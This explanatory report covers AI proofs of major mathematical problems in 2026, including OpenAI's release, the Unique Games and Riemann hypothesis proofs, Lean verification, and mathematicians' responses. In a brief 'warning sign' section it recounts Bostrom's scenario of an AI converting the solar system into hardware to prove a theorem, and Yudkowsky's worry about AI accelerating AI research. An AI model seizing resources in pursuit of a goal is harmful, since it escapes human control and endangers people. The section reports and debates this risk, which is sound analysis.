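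It would also help to know how many times the model tried each problem and how long it spent on the failures, because the three-hour average covers only the published results. If each failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI paid for about eleven attempts per result, at a total of roughly $1,100 to $11,000. All 372 results would then have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, less than the Navier–Stokes proof at public prices.

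The model behind the release is probably much better at solving open problems than GPT-6 Astra. Of the 68 Erdős conjectures Bloom selected, 17 had been solved by late October, and many of those solutions came from the release. Astra had solved two of the 68 in its official run. But OpenAI's model may have had more attempts or a larger budget than Astra.

### The advisory group

OpenAI had announced the results before releasing them. On 21 September, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that had surprised its own mathematicians. The company was taking advice on how to release such work.

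The advice came from a new group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In response to a public protest by mathematicians, OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They agreed with OpenAI to set up an independent group instead, and invited others to join. The nine members of the group, called AGMAI, are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Hairer and Srivastava had also helped to organise First Proof. Members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

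Over 600 people answered AGMAI's request for views on how companies should release mathematical results. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, the group first recommends that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. The other recommendations cover what a company should do if it has such results anyway. OpenAI partly followed several of them.

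| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined, calling such tests important for developing research tools |
| Put papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and average computing for the rest |
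| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Had formalized 300 main results by 8 October |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | Gave the approximate number attempted |
| Search the literature for related ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Fund work on understanding the results, with existing nonprofits deciding how to spend the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

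The missing prompts are the hardest omission to excuse. If most results came from a single prompt, publishing all the prompts should have been easy. The prompts would show whether OpenAI's staff had suggested an approach, as they sometimes did in the first round of First Proof.

The Association for Human Mathematics objected the next day that OpenAI had ignored the advisory group's central premise. AHM (2026) described the publication of over 700 files at once as "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The complaint is only partly fair, because AGMAI also asked companies to release significant results as soon as possible, and OpenAI already had more than 100 by 21 September. But OpenAI does seem to have carried on after receiving the advice. Among the papers that Aaronson links to, the one on matrix multiplication is dated 2 October and two on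 quantum computing are dated 5 October, though the mathematics may have been done before the papers were written up.

Before the recommendations appeared, Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that companies might ignore the advice or use it for publicity. He joined because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about the companies' standards and then refuse to say how to improve them when asked. Jerome Buzzi replied that a company with the slightest interest in academic standards could have hired mathematicians to help meet them. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the release as drawing on the group's advice, but the group stressed that its role was not an endorsement.

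### The Unique Games Conjecture

Aaronson's post gives the most detailed early reading of one of the proofs, that of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many small conditions. Each variable takes one of k values, and each condition links two variables so that any value of one allows exactly one value of the other. For example, let x, y and z take the values 0, 1 and 2, and count in a circle, so that 2 + 1 = 0. The conditions might be

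y = x + 1, z = y + 1, x = z + 1

Setting x = 0 forces y = 1 and z = 2, and the third condition then holds too. If the third condition were x = z + 2, at most two of the three could hold together.

It is easy to find out whether all the conditions of such a puzzle can hold. One picks a variable, tries each of its k values and follows the consequences. In 2002 Subhash Khot, then a doctoral student, conjectured that the task becomes very hard once a few conditions may fail. In one version, the computer has to distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the conditions can hold together from puzzles in which no more than 1% can. The conjecture is that for some k this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The same should be true however close the two percentages are to 100 and 0, with a larger k if necessary. (For 1%, k must be at least 100,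 because random guessing satisfies each condition with probability 1/k.)

Computer scientists care about the conjecture mainly because of its consequences. One concerns Max Cut, the problem of splitting the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The standard method first solves an easier problem, which places the points on a sphere in many dimensions and pushes the two ends of each edge apart. It then cuts the sphere in half at random and uses the halves as the two groups. An edge whose ends are at an angle θ counts as (1 − cos θ)/2 in the easier problem, and the random cut separates its ends with probability θ/π. The second number is smallest compared with the first at about 134°, where the ratio is

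0.744 / 0.847 ≈ 0.878

The method therefore achieves, on average, at least 87.8% of the best possible split. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and it has similar consequences for many other optimization problems. OpenAI's proof rules out a fast method with a better guarantee, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, started reading the proof on the evening of its release. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes the text messages she sent him that night in his post. Proofs in this area usually start from a problem already known to be hard and replace each of its variables with a large, redundant table. In the best-known scheme, the long code, the table has one entry for every set of possible values, which records whether the variable's value is in that set.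 The table has 8 entries if there are three possible values, and 2^100 if there are 100. A noise test then compares the entry for a random set with the entry for a slightly altered set. Correct tables should nearly always pass (completeness), and any table that passes often enough should resemble the correct tables for only a few values (soundness).

Moshkovitz found that OpenAI's proof used a recursive construction she had never seen, which she called "some alien craziness", instead of the long code or the later short code. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with citations that were often irrelevant and confusing. To get usable completeness and soundness claims, she had to ask GPT-6 Astra, which assembled them from statements scattered through the paper. The paper also relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility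 results didn't rule this out.

Moshkovitz formed these impressions in one evening, and the theorem has a Lean proof, so her complaints are about the explanation. But other researchers would want to learn from the proof how it gets around a known obstacle. She still thinks there may be a more natural proof, based on a different code. She also noticed that OpenAI had proved the main consequences, including the one for Max Cut, without using the conjecture.

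Aaronson wrote on 7 October that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the collection. The Unique Games paper would probably have scored badly for exposition and attribution in the third round of First Proof. But not every paper has poor citations. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that two papers on a favourite technique of his, one of which he co-wrote, appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative.

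### A paper finished in three days

On Friday 11 September, a friend asked Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whether he was about to solve a famous problem. Minzer thought the question was a joke until he heard rumours that OpenAI had a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. He had worked on related questions for seven years. A few months earlier, he and his doctoral students Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang had proved the 4-to-1 games conjecture, in which each value of one variable is compatible with four values of the other. It implies that even if a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour, finding such a colouring with any larger fixed number of colours is NP-hard.

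The three were still writing up the proof, which could have taken months, but on Monday 14 September they posted 95 pages, with a note on the first page that the mathematics was complete but the paper was not yet in the state they wanted. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives this account, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) also reports that they rushed to publish.

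They were right to worry about being overshadowed. OpenAI's release three weeks later included the 2-to-1 games conjecture, which is stronger than their result, and the Unique Games Conjecture itself. OpenAI's Unique Games paper is dated 23 September, twelve days after the rumour reached Minzer, so news of the result had probably spread before the paper was finished. Their rush secured them credit but left readers with an unfinished paper, as had happened with the Euler result that Buckmaster and Alpöge hurried out a week earlier.

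### Problem lists as targets

Mathematicians have long published lists of open problems to draw attention to a field and give students something to aim at. Dave Anderson of Ohio State University calls such a list "a bullseye painted on your field" in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026). The title presumably alludes to Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilisations hide because others may destroy any that reveal their location.

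Anderson tested his claim on a list of open problems in his own subject, algebraic combinatorics, that Sam Hopkins maintains on a blog. He asked Claude which three problems were most suitable for an AI system to attempt, then gave those to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. He supplied no mathematical ideas, only encouragement such as "Keep going!". The models struggled with one problem and produced apparent solutions to the other two within a couple of hours. Anderson had not carefully checked or formalized the solutions, but thought they looked good enough to send to a journal's referees. Because a model had picked the problems that looked easiest, two out of three isn't the success rate for the whole list, though someone looking for a quick publication would pick problems the same way.

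Anyone can now set AI agents to work on open problems on a much larger scale. Left to Solve, a website that collects open problems for AI agents, lists 57,410, including 1,939 with Lean statements. A user copies one line into an agent, which then works on a problem, and the result counts if a proof checker accepts it. The site has a public leaderboard and, unlike most companies, also keeps a "graveyard" of failed attempts.

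For a doctoral student, the danger is that somebody's model will solve the problem before the student does. A quarter of Bloom's selected Erdős conjectures fell in less than two months. If that pace continued, a problem's chance of surviving a three-year project would be

0.75^18 ≈ 0.6%

That pace can't be typical, because so many of the solutions came from one release and the remaining problems are probably harder. But even at a tenth of that pace, about 40% of the problems would be solved within three years. An unpublished question is safer, because anyone who pastes it into a model knows what it is.

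Withholding questions would also worsen the shortage of good open problems. Tao (2026) argues that people are using these problems up faster than new ones appear, and compares the result to a shortage of drinking water beside an ocean. Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but the answer would teach nobody anything. This weakens the second premise behind mathematical tests, that difficulty has no ceiling. Hard questions will never run out, but companies that want to impress mathematicians and students who want careers both need questions that mathematicians care about.

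### What mathematicians are changing

So far there is more evidence of mathematicians preparing to keep questions private than of them doing so. *AI and Mathematical Research*, a German position paper (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026), calls for unpublished research to be protected by default and says that nobody should exploit privileged access to other people's research information. In late October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how research should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that university departments consider accepting research statements that don't mention future plans. These statements are a standard part of job applications and have traditionally described what the applicant would work on next.

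The same report recommends that mathematicians stop placing the most value on the first proof of a result, especially when an AI tool could produce one with little work. It also recommends that departments give credit for posing new questions, turning verified AI proofs into readable mathematics, and independently proving results that an AI system has also proved. If universities had already done this, Minzer and his students would have had less reason to hurry. But hiring committees would have to follow these recommendations, and they can recognise a first proof much more easily than a good explanation.

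The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that experts expect the upheaval to hit graduate students hardest. Henry Bradford told Proofs and Prompts he fears that bright young people will no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. These are predictions, and it is too early to see any effect on the number of students or on the problems their supervisors give them.

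Mathematicians who admired the results still disagreed about the release. Henry Wilton cares about more than a dozen of the problems on OpenAI's list, but said that the release would be a great way to destroy the mathematical community if that were the aim. He argued that open problems are a resource mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that OpenAI was using them for its own financial interests. Sauer, after seeing his technique in two unrelated solutions, thinks that mathematicians would shrink their role if they retreated to whatever still seems uniquely human, and that they should take a much broader view of what they do. Moshkovitz, whose main research goal had just been achieved by a model, could imagine a future that was "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, because AI could help to check them and carry them out.

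## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by computer but not yet understood

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with an internal Claude model. Several independent programs have checked the proof, so the hypothesis is now a theorem, but nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument.

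### Primes and the zeta function

Near a large number x, about one whole number in log x is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. Up to a trillion there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the estimate is too high by only about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error is never much larger than √x. More exactly, it is at most

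√x × log x / (8π)

for every x above 2,657. For a trillion, that is about 1.1 million.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked this error to the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum converges only when the real part of s is above 1, but Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. All the other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. In *The Riemann Hypothesis and other unsolved problems*, Evans (2025) quotes Riemann's admission that he had put aside the search for a proof after "some fleeting vain attempts".

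Each non-trivial zero adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the wave from a zero with real part β grows like x^β. If a zero had real part 0.6 instead of 0.5, its wave would be about 16 times as large at x = 1 trillion and ten billion times as large at x = 10^100. The zeros' real parts are symmetric about 1/2, so a zero at 0.4 would imply another at 0.6. The error in estimating the count is therefore as small as possible when every zero has real part 1/2.

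Alpöge also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in evenly spaced sequences, such as the primes ending in 7. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians often use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much broader families of functions, which the proof doesn't cover.

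Thousands of published results assume one of these hypotheses. For example, Gary Miller's test for primes tries small numbers on a candidate n. If the generalized hypothesis is true, any n that isn't prime will fail for some number up to 2(log n)², so a 100-digit n needs at most about 106,000 trials.

The Riemann hypothesis's difficulty added to its fame. In March 2026, Terence Tao said that mathematicians valued the problem partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (quoted in Kai Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). If Tao was right, the hypothesis was an unusually good test of whether a model could do more than adapt known techniques.

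### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, credits himself with the early direction of the work and Claude with most of the later mathematics. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right setting to try this on the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

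The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. A non-zero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting each as many times as it is repeated. To limit the number of points on a curve, Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated m times at every point, so the curve has at most D/m points. If the degree is 100 and each zero is repeated five times, the curve has at most 20 points.

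A repeated zero is one where the polynomial's derivative is also zero, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Claude replaced the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind. Each lift serves as one more repetition. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this detail to astonish other mathematicians.

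His timeline runs for 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. According to Mowshowitz, it starts with an idea from OpenAI's 6 October release, so Claude and Alpöge had a rival's published mathematics to build on. There seems to be no public figure for the computing they used.

Alpöge's account is also the only evidence of who did what, and it comes from an employee of a company whose shares had started trading the day before. He says the cynical reading of the timing is false. Whether the theorem is true doesn't depend on his account, but any estimate of how much Claude can do alone has to rely on it.

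### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published the proof only in Lean. It has about 17 million lines, 14 times as many as the formal proof of the unit distance result, and no comments. He wrote that a version in ordinary language had passed 250,000 pages, and many news outlets repeated the figure. 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026) reports that he later apologised and said it was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages, most of which Alpöge thinks will turn out to be unnecessary. A referee reading 20 pages a day would need about eight years to read them all.

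The Lean community took about one day to work through four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published on his blog nine days earlier for proofs of this kind, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026).

Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement is correct. Alpöge had used the definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so he couldn't have adjusted it to suit his proof. Slightly rewritten, it is

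```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
  (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

This means that if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because ζ is infinite there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

Dozens of people compiled all 175,187 files of the code without errors and got the same raw proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes.

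The third is whether the code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Volunteers wrote a separate file that states the theorem, leaves the proof blank and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, one of them comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the one in the file. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so the definition of the zeta function had not been changed. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

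The last question is whether every step is valid. Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recorded these results on the day of the release:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | All 175,187 files, one by one | Accepted |
| lean4lean | All 175,187 files, one by one | Accepted, five of them after he raised a limit on computing steps |
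| nanoda, written in the language Rust | The full raw proof | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche | The full raw proof | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |

An older version of con-leche had returned no verdict because it didn't support one of the proof's definitions. Maier reports that some slower runs were still unfinished on 22 November, but no checker has rejected the proof.

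On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the result. A mistake would now require the same kind of bug in several programs that different people wrote in different languages. con-leche and another checker, con-ron, also have formal proofs that they never accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound. The checkers read the raw proof as plain data, so hidden code in Alpöge's files couldn't have interfered with them. Sutherland's use of Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run his checks would be a weakness if nobody else had repeated them.

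People still have to trust Mathlib's definitions, but these are short, and experts had read them before anyone knew of a proof.

A week earlier, theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to a larger proof of this kind, a Lean project of 240 million lines that took a supercomputer more than 240,000 processor hours to build. It confirms the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros with an imaginary part up to 100 million. That covers about 250 million zeros above the real axis and leaves infinitely many unchecked, so the length of a formal proof is a poor guide to how much it proves.

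### What mathematicians learned in October and November

Specialists understood the quasi-Riemann proof much sooner. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Earlier results had not ruled out zeros whose real parts get closer to 1 as their imaginary parts grow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported less than two weeks after the release that number theorists had unpacked the argument. They could do this partly because it used techniques that two of them, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

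So mathematicians learned that their existing tools were stronger than they had thought, and they could use this knowledge at once. Tao published a sketch of a related proof from the same period, which rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of L-functions extremely close to 1. A day later, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited readers to use AI to explore how such arguments connect with an older problem about number systems with unique factorization. He wanted them to use AI to increase human understanding rather than replace it.

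From the November proof, mathematicians have so far gained mainly a theorem they can use. Volunteers combined Alpöge's files with an existing formalization to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about σ(n), the sum of all the numbers that divide n. It holds for every n above 5,040:

σ(n) < e^γ × n × log log n

Here e^γ is about 1.781. For n = 10,080, the left side is 39,312 and the right side is about 39,878. People can obtain this result without understanding Alpöge's argument, because Lean treats the hypothesis as an established fact.

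It is harder to judge how much new mathematics the proof contains. Tao wrote on the day of the release that it appeared to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a web of connections between number theory and symmetry. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, denying that something nobody can understand is a proof at all.

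People have started to work through the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it. Alpöge expects others to greatly simplify the argument. Mathematicians are also reading a proposed proof of about 940 pages by Alessandro Masullo, who used no AI. He says it is far from ready, but he released it early because of Alpöge's announcement.

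Proving the full Riemann hypothesis was a much harder test, but the weaker October result may matter more for other theorems. Radziwiłł said that "the vast majority of consequences" of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

### What the proof measures

The proof shows that an expert and an internal Claude model could settle the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks, but not how likely they were to succeed. For outsiders to judge that, Anthropic would have to disclose how many other famous problems its staff had tried, how many approaches to this one had failed, and how much all of it cost.

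At least one earlier attempt to prove the hypothesis failed. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* describes that attempt, which used Claude and led to a different breakthrough. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had yet made any progress on the hypothesis itself.

It is also unclear how much depended on Alpöge. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) considers him perhaps the most successful individual at getting AI to prove new theorems, but can't tell how much of his success comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing. Separating the two would require giving the same model to other number theorists and giving Alpöge other models.

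The result also does not show that Anthropic's model is better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had worked on the Riemann hypothesis in September, but the company soon moved them to Navier–Stokes, and they did not have the October results that Alpöge started from.

A fair comparison is now nearly impossible, because future models may learn from the published proof. Anthropic could still rerun the model it used in November, without internet access or Alpöge's hints, and count how often it succeeds, much as Epoch AI did with GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős problems.

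### A warning sign?

Some people treated the Riemann hypothesis as a test of AI long before anyone could run such a test. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware after being asked to prove the hypothesis. After Alpöge's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

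Yudkowsky's argument, which Mowshowitz quotes, has two main parts. First, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, whereas the earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. Second, the methods behind the proof should work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. That material isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce some that is.

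A week before the proof appeared, forecasters on Metaculus expected one around 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Tao had suggested people and AI might prove the hypothesis together by 2050. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so the surprise was somewhat smaller than these dates suggest. The proof is still good evidence that AI mathematics is advancing faster than most informed people thought.

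However, naming a test in advance doesn't make it a valid test of danger. Bostrom's story is about what an AI might do to reach a harmless-sounding goal. It doesn't imply that any AI able to prove the hypothesis would be dangerous, and Claude produced a proof without seizing any hardware. People probably chose the problem as a warning sign because they assumed that only a very general intelligence could solve it. Kai Williams suggests that they may have been wrong, and that models may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding.

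That reply doesn't refute Yudkowsky's second argument, because AI research involves a lot of code and mathematics. The argument depends on how closely AI research resembles proving theorems. A proof checker gives a definite result, and con-leche checked even this proof in three minutes. Testing a new training method may require an expensive experiment with a noisy result, and there is no agreed test for whether a model is safe. But many narrower research tasks, such as making a program run faster, can be checked quickly and reliably. Progress on those could speed up AI development even if the rest stayed difficult.

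In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, the startling move by the program AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The comparison can support either side, because AlphaGo had overtaken people at something very hard but could only play Go. Claude is far more general, so its success in mathematics is more worrying than AlphaGo's in Go, though how much more depends on evidence from outside mathematics.

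### The famous problems that remain

Four of the seven Millennium problems are still open:

- **P versus NP:** whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.
- **The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture:** how to tell whether certain cubic equations have infinitely many solutions in fractions.
- **The Hodge conjecture:** which features of a many-dimensional shape come from smaller shapes defined by polynomial equations.
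- **The Yang–Mills problem:** whether the equations behind the forces inside atomic nuclei have a rigorous quantum version in which the lightest particle has positive mass.

The generalized Riemann hypothesis also remains open for the broader families of L-functions, although Alpöge expects his method to extend to some of them. Mowshowitz reports that in the week after the proof, bettors on prediction markets raised the estimated chance of a solution to P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%, which he considers an overreaction.

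A solution to any of the four would be remarkable, but four problems make a poor benchmark. If they were equally hard and a model solved one, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. They are almost certainly not equally hard, and nobody knows which is easiest for a model. The score would also stay the same for months or years and then jump, so a company could learn little from it about whether this month's model was better than last month's.

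Mathematics has many other deep questions, and Persiflage expects results of similar significance soon if AI keeps improving at its recent pace. Specialists could select a few hundred of these questions, as Bloom did with 68 of the Erdős conjectures, and companies could report every failure. That would measure progress much better than waiting for the next Millennium problem to be solved. But few people outside mathematics would recognise the problems' names, so a company would have less to gain from solving them.

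## The Fields medallists' declaration: whether solving problems stands in for understanding

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a protest about how AI companies use mathematics. The medal, the best-known prize in the subject, goes to a few mathematicians aged 40 or under every four years. The signatories include Pierre Deligne, who won in 1978, and Yu Deng, who won that summer. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that "the push by AI companies to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark" harms mathematics, because a solution matters mainly for the understanding people gain in finding it.

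### What the medallists asked for

The declaration came out of about a week of discussions among the medallists. Tao (2026) reprints it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and regrets that there was no time to consult more widely. He had long been one of the most prominent optimists about AI in mathematics. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Two days before the declaration, Tao called the video "that infamous advertisement" and wrote that companies were racing to build powerful AI regardless of its value to society.

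By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The medallists diagnose a problem and want mathematicians, companies and society to address it urgently, but they propose no rules and never explicitly ask the companies to stop. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich and one of the two respondents, was "completely dissatisfied". He writes that corporations of course have different goals from mathematicians. He had hoped that 25 medallists would use their standing to change how their own profession rewards work.

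The omission is less serious because a detailed list of recommendations already existed. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) came out on 2 June, after eight months of work by a group of 16. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and it had 2,616 signatures later that month. The group asks mathematicians to disclose the AI tools and computing they use, to look for the earlier work behind an AI-generated result, and to take full responsibility for its correctness. The group also objects to companies announcing results in press releases "on market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate them.

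### The argument as a case of Goodhart's law

The medallists' argument has four steps:

1. The main goal of mathematics is understanding.
2. Solving a famous problem used to be good evidence of new understanding, because people had to develop new ideas to do it.
3. AI can solve such problems without anyone gaining that understanding.
4. A race for solutions therefore no longer serves the goal, and it does harm through rushed papers, missing credit and lost training for students.

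This is a case of Goodhart's law. The medallists call solving problems "a tool and proxy", and the proxy became less reliable once companies aimed at it directly. Some invented numbers show by how much. Suppose a field that develops new ideas has a 20% chance of solving a certain famous problem within ten years, and a field that doesn't has a 1% chance. A solution is then 20 times as likely in the first field. Now add an AI system that has a 50% chance of solving the problem whatever the mathematicians do. The chances become

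1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% and 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 50.5%

A solution is now only 1.2 times as likely in the field with new ideas as in the one without them, so it is very weak evidence of new ideas.

For the companies, a solution is evidence of what their model can do, and that evidence is just as good if nobody understands the proof. Solving problems can therefore stop being a good measure of mathematicians' understanding while remaining a good measure of a model's ability, and a company has no reason of its own to notice.

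But weaker evidence of understanding doesn't mean that there is less understanding. The medallists' claim that the race does harm needs its own support.

### Whether understanding is the goal

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a line from the topologist William Thurston, another Fields medallist: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." A commenter in Hacker News' *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* quotes a longer passage, in which Thurston says that even Fermat's Last Theorem matters less for what it states than for the mathematics people developed in response to it. Harris (2026), a number theorist at Columbia University who helped write the Leiden Declaration, likewise calls human understanding the primary goal in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*.

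Timothy Gowers disagrees, which is the main reason he refused to sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of attitudes, with some mathematicians solving problems in order to understand and others, including him, seeking understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He fears that the letter tells people like him that their mathematical temperament is wrong. (He discloses that OpenAI gives him free and sometimes early access to models but has never paid him.) AI threatens the problem-solving that motivates mathematicians like Gowers, a loss the medallists hardly mention. Nicholas Williams, a mathematician who sent a reaction to Proofs and Prompts after OpenAI's October release, felt sad for those who simply like solving problems.

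Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind who wrote the other response to the declaration, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". People use satellite navigation without knowing how to determine longitude, and he thinks they should likewise welcome mathematical truths that they find useful but don't understand. Volunteers have already used the Riemann hypothesis to prove Robin's inequality while nobody could explain the proof of the hypothesis. But the ideas behind a theorem are often more useful than its statement. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects practical value to come if and when people understand the ideas in them, unless they leave that work to AI too.

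None of this defeats the argument, because it needs only the weaker premise that understanding is a main purpose of mathematics. Gowers agrees that there is a crisis and that people learn a lot from working on problems they never solve. Nguyen himself writes that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding.

### What mathematics rewarded before AI

The medallists overstate the case when they describe solving a famous problem as having been a "certain sign" of new insight. Nguyen points to the classification of finite simple groups (the basic building blocks of finite symmetry), whose proof fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved needed only small changes to known techniques, and a person who had solved them the same way would have shown little new insight either. A solution was the most reliable sign of insight when many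 good mathematicians had already tried the known methods on the problem and failed.

Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, published his essay in April 2026, before AI had solved any of the most famous problems. He argues that the profession has rewarded theorems at the expense of definitions and explanation since long before AI. In his half-joking account of the unwritten rules, a definition earns no points, an explanation of known work counts against its author, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He quotes G. H. Hardy, a leading British mathematician of the twentieth century, who wrote that exposition "is work for second-rate minds".

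Bessis's best evidence is his own career. One of his preprints introduced new definitions in a small branch of algebra. Once he had found them, the main theorem took only a few pages, but he never submitted the paper to a journal. Other people's work with those definitions went into a 700-page book. Bessis himself used one of the definitions to prove a well-known conjecture, which permanently raised his standing. He now calls the David Bessis who proved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David Bessis who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

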